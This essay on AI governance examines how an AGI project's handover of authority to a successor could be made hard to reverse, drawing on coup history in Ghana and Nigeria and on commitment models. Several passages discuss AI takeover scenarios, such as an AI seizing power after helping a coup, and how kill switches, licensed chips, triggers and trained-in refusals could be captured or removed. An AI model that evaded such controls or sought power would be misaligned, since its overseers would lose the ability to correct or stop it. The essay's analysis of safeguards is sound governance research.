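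An AGI project's reversal might also be permanent. In all four countries, soldiers who returned to power eventually gave it up again, often because they could not govern well without civilians. Davidson and his co-authors think that leaders who used AI to take power could keep it indefinitely. If so, nobody could use lessons from a first reversal to prevent a second.

### What critics answer

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. Regimes control people partly through fear of punishment, but they cannot imprison an AI agent, and autonomous systems may develop in ways that no ruler can predict. If so, a project's leaders would be unwise to rely on the systems they had kept, but this would protect a new government only if the leaders understood it. Forethought points out that someone who wrongly believed an AI was loyal might still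 attempt a coup with its help. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can shift power towards the people who control it, but argues that concentration alone does not prove catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Davidson and his co-authors' explanation is that strikes and civil disobedience lose their force when machines can do the strikers' work. But that depends on how much of the work machines can do. If a project still needed people to supply its chips and keep its power stations running, those people could refuse to cooperate, as civil servants can under a junta.

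AI might also strengthen a civilian government. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that AI could improve record keeping and coordination and reduce corruption, depending on whether it supports or replaces human oversight. Good records would make it easier to find out what an AGI project still held after the handover. But if the project had built the record-keeping system, the new government would have to trust the body it was trying to check.

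Forethought's publications also differ on whether there should be a single project. MacAskill wants at least a temporary monopoly, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that centralisation could reduce racing and theft, but would avoid it unless it is needed to reduce other risks, because rival projects with similar abilities could watch each other. A monopoly makes a handover more important and a reversal easier. Several projects might prevent any one of them from reversing a handover, but none might have a large enough lead to stop and wait for a treaty. MacAskill has moved somewhat towards the second view. He says he has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the proposal, partly because he now thinks a fairly muted intelligence explosion is more likely.

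The most radical objection comes from a reader commenting on *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, who thinks AGI leads to a takeover by AI whether or not it obeys people. In this reader's view, humans would stay in charge only if the AGI gave governments the means to stop anyone from building another and then deleted itself. The nearest historical match is Costa Rica's abolition of its army. But that army was already weak, whereas an AGI project would be at its strongest when it had to give up its system, and its staff would still know how they had built it.

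## What could make an AGI project's handover hard to reverse?

An AGI project that sincerely gives up authority still has to convince its successor that nobody in the project will take it back. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a similar problem between countries, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if its lead made that easy. The aim is to remove the rivals' reason to attack before the lead grows too large. If the project still had its chips, models and staff, its successor would be in much the same position as those rivals, except that the successor could also give the project lawful orders.

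### How large would a penalty have to be?

Patell and Guest give two reasons why ordinary assurances fail. Powerful AI might make its owner so strong that today's penalties no longer deter it. Intentions can also change, because new people take over or the same people want more once they can have it. Nigeria's Obasanjo kept his promise to stay out of power, but officers who remained in the army later seized it.

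Their model compares a restrained government, which gains nothing from dominating others, with an aggressive one, which gains an amount $V$. If breaking its promise costs $m$, the aggressive government keeps the promise only if

$$m \geq V$$

Some invented numbers show which kinds of cost can help. Suppose domination is worth 100 to the aggressive government.

| What it pays | Result if it keeps the promise | Result if it breaks the promise | What it does |
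|---|---|---|---|
| A penalty of 30 for breaking the promise | 0 | 70 | Breaks it |
| A deposit of 30, returned only if it keeps the promise | 0 | 70 | Breaks it |
| A penalty or deposit of 120 | 0 | −20 | Keeps it |
| A payment of 120 at the start, never returned | −120 | −20 | Breaks it |

A government can't commit itself by making a payment it never gets back, however large, because the payment is the same whatever the government does later. Nor does the payment show that the government is trustworthy, since an aggressive government has more to gain from being left alone and will gladly pay. So an AGI project could spend large sums on gestures of goodwill without making a reversal any less attractive.

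The table assumes that domination is certain to succeed. If an attempt worked only one time in five, it would be worth 20 before the penalty, and a penalty of 30 would be enough. This effect of a lower chance of success is probably the most useful link with the coup cases, where governments survived mostly by making coups likely to fail. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make domination impossible.

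They are more hopeful about realistic situations, in which rivals do not know whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would use it. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. An AGI project's successor would be less uncertain, because the project would already have shown that it could govern.

### A dated promise or treaty

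A treaty can set the date on which the project's authority ends and the steps leading up to it. This has few drawbacks, although a fixed date could force a handover during a safety crisis. Nigeria's 1975 junta announced five stages, which let outsiders see whether it was on schedule, and it largely kept to them. But someone must also be able to punish delays. Babangida, a later Nigerian military ruler, postponed his handover twice and then annulled the election.

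*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, treats a public promise as a fairly weak commitment. Whoever breaks it loses credibility and perhaps some goodwill. Patell and Guest doubt that even this loss would matter much to a country that no longer needed other countries, and its voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise that had become inconvenient.

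A treaty would be stronger if delaying the handover required a vote. Under the 2015 United Nations resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, which Patell and Guest describe, any participant could report a serious breach, and sanctions then returned automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An AGI treaty could similarly end the project's authority on the agreed date unless a large majority of members voted to extend it. Forethought's draft treaty has no such rule.

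Chips that need a licence to run might enforce the deadline. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* discusses them mainly as a way to check compliance with agreements between countries. If the successor issued the licences, the project's chips would stop working when a licence expired. Such chips seem possible in principle but could take several years to develop and deploy, and the project would have to use them from the start.

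The promise may not have to last forever. Patell and Guest point out that a rival needs reassurance only until it catches up or the strategic situation otherwise changes. That makes a treaty more useful for gaining a few years than as a permanent settlement.

### Protection and income for the outgoing staff

The successor can also give the project's staff more reason not to retake control, by promising not to prosecute them for honest decisions and by paying them well after they leave. Ghana is the best evidence for this. Rawlings took power back after handing it over in 1979 with little more than an indemnity. He stayed out after the 2001 handover, when he also had a party that could win elections.

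Promising amnesty is morally troubling because people who abused their position would escape punishment. It can also encourage the next attempt to take power, as Thailand's repeated amnesties suggest. A narrower promise that covered past decisions but excluded any attempt to regain control would avoid some of these problems.

If AI makes the world much richer, a fixed payment that is huge today could also soon look trivial. Patell and Guest suggest that a deposit could grow with the economy, or could consist of things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. For staff, a share of the successor's future income would be simpler than artefacts.

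The successor could still stop paying the staff, as elected governments could in the models of military rule. If the project controlled the income, for example by running a profitable service, the staff would trust the payments more, but the project would also keep part of its power. Even generous payments can fail. Turkey's army intervened in 1971 and 1980, when its officers had their own conglomerate. A project has fewer people than an army, so one or two leaders who wanted power more than money might be enough to take back control.

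### Moving command to the successor

Ghana and Nigeria offer the clearest examples of how to make a handover hard to reverse. In Ghana, Kufuor kept most of Rawlings's soldiers but changed who gave them orders. In Nigeria, Obasanjo removed 93 officers before they could organise. Shonekan's earlier interim government had controlled Nigeria's ministries but not its army, and Abacha replaced the commanders himself before taking power. An AGI project's successor could similarly take over the guards, the access keys, the hiring of senior staff and the right to rewrite the AI's instructions, preferably all on the same day.

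*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* has the most detailed plan for controlling such a project from within. It assumes that the United States government runs the project, and recommends several checks:

- A civilian board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to approve or forbid large training runs and particular uses of a model inside the project.
- Four checkpoints at which the board would need a supermajority to let work continue: before the main training stage, after it, before internal use, and before the model gets access to new systems or data.
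- A right for any member of the technical staff to stop a training run for a short time, with more senior approval for a longer pause.
- An internal audit team, possibly under its own inspector general, and a separate team that only estimates risk.
- A protected channel for dissent, in which a representative could speak for a worried employee who wanted to stay anonymous.

The AGI board resembles the one that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons facilities, except that the AGI board could say no, while the nuclear board mostly makes recommendations. The president appoints up to five experts to the nuclear board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party.

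These checks target dangerous AI more than disloyal people. The proposal doesn't cover concentration of power, apart from its plans for an "internal coup", which might involve emergency shutdowns or military intervention. After a handover, the successor would have to appoint the board and receive its reports. Otherwise, the old leaders could keep control through a body meant to check them.

The right to pause is still useful against a reversal because it gives junior staff a lawful way to refuse. In Nigeria in 1983 a guards captain refused to arrest President Shagari and warned him, but the plotters had enough other troops to win. A single engineer who paused the machines would face the same problem if the project's leaders could restart them without him. Under the proposal, the president could also order a halt, but security would require cutting the data centres off from outside networks,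 so the order would have to go through a designated person inside and would depend on that person's reliability.

The successor also needs people who understand what they command. Shagari put a professor of mathematics in charge of defence, while generals ran the army. An AGI board would have a similar shortage of expertise, because most specialists may already work for the project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests drawing on independent testing organisations, and cites a survey in which most of 111 AI experts had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

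Rewriting the AI's instructions could make the successor less dependent on human loyalty. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system would need principles that override its operators' orders, much as we might want soldiers to refuse illegal ones. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, with a public process for changing it. Similarly, a project's AI could be instructed not to help former leaders regain control after a handover. But methods for making AI follow such rules still sometimes fail, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply train the refusals away, so the protection would fail if former staff kept a hidden copy.

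Transferring command can also leave its new holder with fewer checks. Turkey's government gained control over its army partly by weakening the judges and officials who might have restrained a president. Someone would also need the power to remove an AGI project's successor.

### Splitting control

Splitting control prevents any one member of the successor body from acting alone. Forethought proposes doing this with shared keys and kill switches. Turkey did something loosely similar after 2016, when it put more armed force outside the generals' command.

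Patell and Guest's version for chips is an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable until the owner has kept its promise. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and go on using them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. With an ordinary deposit, the owner can wait to get its money back and then break the promise. Chips avoid this problem because they could stay abroad indefinitely while still doing useful work.

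An AGI project could rent computing power from its successor in the same way. Rawlings's supporters seized armoured cars inside the army's own base, but chips guarded by someone else would be harder to take. A strong enough project might still capture them. Patell and Guest argue that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack elsewhere, so the attacker would have to strike both places at once.

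Splitting control slows the project down, and any member with a veto could use it to extract favours. Splitting control can also conflict with security. The data centres in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* have no outside connection, which rules out remote shutdown, while Forethought wants leaders in several countries to hold shutdown switches. Each member could instead keep its own staff at every site, but that would give more people a chance to steal the model.

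Shared keys also protect the weights least while the model is running. The project has to unlock them to run the model, and whoever controls the machines then might be able to copy the weights.

### Giving comparable capability to several parties

If several governments or companies had systems about as good as the project's, a leader who tried to take power could expect resistance from the others. Ghana's Rawlings similarly protected himself from his generals with a separate commando force. But a rival force helps only if the person it is meant to check cannot choose its commander. In Nigeria in 1993, Babangida chose Dogonyaro to balance Abacha, and Abacha cancelled the appointment within weeks.

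The main risks of giving several parties copies of the weights are theft, misuse and racing. Each copy is another target for thieves, and the arrangement is hard to undo once a party has the weights. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival who stole the weights could close much of a technological gap at minimal cost. For the same reason, a project could easily equip others if it wanted to.

Whether capable parties would restrain each other depends partly on what each expects the others to do. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, a situation in which both sides prefer to cooperate but each would rather defect if the other does. In their illustration, two countries get 10 each if neither races to superintelligence and 1 each if both do. A country that races alone gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability $p$, holding back is better when

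$$10p \;\geq\; 2p + (1-p)$$

so $p$ has to be at least about 11%. We can apply this to several parties that could each try to seize power. If succeeding alone were worth 9 instead of 2, each would need to be at least 50% confident in the other. If it were worth more than 10, mutual trust would no longer be enough.

Equal capability among the parties may protect a handover when none of them expects to gain much by moving first. It protects poorly if a small lead can quickly become a large one, or if two parties agree to share power and exclude the rest. Nigeria's senior officers, for example, were often rivals but still cooperated in coups.

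### Destroying or disabling the capability

A project could make its handover hard to reverse by deleting its weights and giving up its chips. Costa Rica's abolition of its army is the nearest case. Deleting most of the project's models but keeping the best one would be more like what happened in Nigeria, where the army shrank but the units that mattered for a coup stayed near Lagos.

The successor would need to check that the systems it knows about have lost their dangerous abilities and that there are no others. Patell and Guest regard both claims as very hard to verify. Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace of what a chip had computed. The successor might have to track large amounts of computing power everywhere to rule out a secret site.

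There is some precedent for building verification tools with a distrusted partner. The United States and the Soviet Union tested seismic monitoring together in 1988 so they could verify compliance with a limit on nuclear tests, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. The paper recommends a similar research effort for AI, outside the core project so that foreign scientists could take part. A successor would probably need that research finished before the handover, because a project that wanted to hide something would have no reason to help afterwards.

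Removing only the dangerous abilities would preserve more of the benefits. But a system good at general research may help people invent weapons even if it refuses to design them. It might also help build a new model without the restrictions. Patell and Guest consider training each system to build only successors with the same limits, but they warn that this could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones and make mistakes harder to correct.

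Their alternative is a trigger that disables key assets after a violation, for example by cutting power to military data centres if the country launches a first strike. A similar trigger could lock an AGI project's chips if someone tried to use them without the successor's permission. False alarms would do a lot of damage, and an enemy might try to cause one. An override would reduce that danger, but the project could seize control of it. Somebody could also build a new system that the trigger couldn't disable.

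### Open global investment

Another approach is to avoid creating a single governing project. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's open global investment model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government rules, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. Different classes of share could carry different numbers of votes, and no foreign country could own more than perhaps 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, and having data centres in several countries would make nationalisation harder.

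The argument is that property rights are older and better tested than any new AGI treaty. Wealthy and politically connected investors would have a personal reason to defend them, and rival countries could share in the profits instead of being shut out. The model is also close to how companies already develop AI, so governments could adopt it quickly.

It might also spread ownership more widely than an American state project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If Americans owned an AGI project equally and nobody else had a share, the world's coefficient for ownership of the project would be about 0.96. World share ownership is also very unequal, but its coefficient is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. These figures are rough, and few people in poor countries could buy enough shares to matter.

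Forethought raises several objections to company-led AGI that also apply here. Nobody designed corporate governance to control political power. A company's AGI would by default be loyal to its chief executive or to the company's decision-making structure, and the chief executive could outwit or collude with the board. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would represent a small part of society. Forethought also expects governments to take over a private project once they understood its importance, probably in haste and without involving other countries.

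A host government's promise not to nationalise the company has the same weakness as a general's promise to stay in barracks, since the government would gain most by breaking it just when the company became most powerful. Foreign investors could protest, and other governments could seize the data centres on their soil as a last resort. That might deter a host that depended on those data centres, but a host with a decisive lead would have less to fear. The host could also restrict exports, leaving foreign shareholders with profits but no access to the strongest systems. Rival countries would therefore probably keep developing their own systems.

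Open global investment seems most promising if progress is gradual and several companies stay close to each other. In that case, there may be little governing power to hand over. But the model also allows a single company to buy up its competitors with government help. If that company pulled far ahead, its managers would have most of the power of a central project, and nobody would have agreed when or how they should give it up.

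### What if the successor needs the capability?

Giving up capability makes the project less of a threat to its successor, but the successor may need that capability to defend itself or to keep AI systems under control.

| Term of the handover | How the project might still return | What the successor gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A dated promise | With everything it had before | Flexibility in a crisis |
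| Protection and income | Through a few people who prefer power | Money, and the chance to punish abuses |
| New commanders | Through loyal staff or a hidden copy | Some expertise |
| Split control | By winning over enough key-holders | Speed |
| Several capable parties | By pulling ahead again | The ability to slow AI down alone |
| Destruction | By rebuilding, if it can get chips | A means of defence and safety research |

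Forethought argues that keeping a single capable project would be safer, at least for a time, mainly because the project would have room to slow down. Even a pause of a few months during an intelligence explosion might be very valuable. A project without close rivals could also hold back dangerous uses while developing helpful ones, and there would be fewer copies of the model to protect. Forethought even favors making the largest training runs three or ten times bigger than they would otherwise be, to give the project enough of a lead to stop when it needed to.

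*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* adds that one body could apply a single set of limits without worrying that a less careful company would overtake it. The paper says pauses will probably be necessary, because researchers may be able to train very advanced models before they can show that those models are safe. A successor that had deleted the project's systems and dismissed its staff could still ban training in its own country, but would find it harder to test what others had built or to respond if a stolen model got loose.

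Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage over other countries, the few people who controlled it would have a similar advantage over their own citizens, which would make a coup far more likely. Strong security could make this worse by concentrating the work in one place and hiding it from the public. Concentrating the work would also give a foreign enemy a single target.

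The safety argument requires a capable organization, but it does not require the people who built the AGI to control it. Ghana and Nigeria kept their armies but replaced the commanders, which gave the new governments most of the protection they needed. An AGI project could try the same with new leaders, guards from outside the project, keys split among several people, and good pay for the researchers who remain. Patell and Guest hope that several measures could work together when each would fail alone. This approach seems better than dissolving the project or leaving its builders in control, but it works only if the successor can tell whether the old staff are obeying it.

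Defensive systems might reduce the conflict a little. Patell and Guest discuss active shields, weapons that could respond to an attack but not start one. Such a weapon must detect who attacked first, and both its owner and its enemies would have reasons to deceive it. A weapon that stops working outside a set area is simpler, because it only has to track its own location. Neither would help much against a reversal at home, where the project's own staff might be operating the weapons.

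### Limits of the comparison

Unlike an army, a model can be copied in secret, but the copy could be out of date within months if competitors are close behind. Controlling the chips needed to train the next model may therefore matter more than finding every old copy. The historical evidence is also limited, because it covers only four countries, all of which had reversals.
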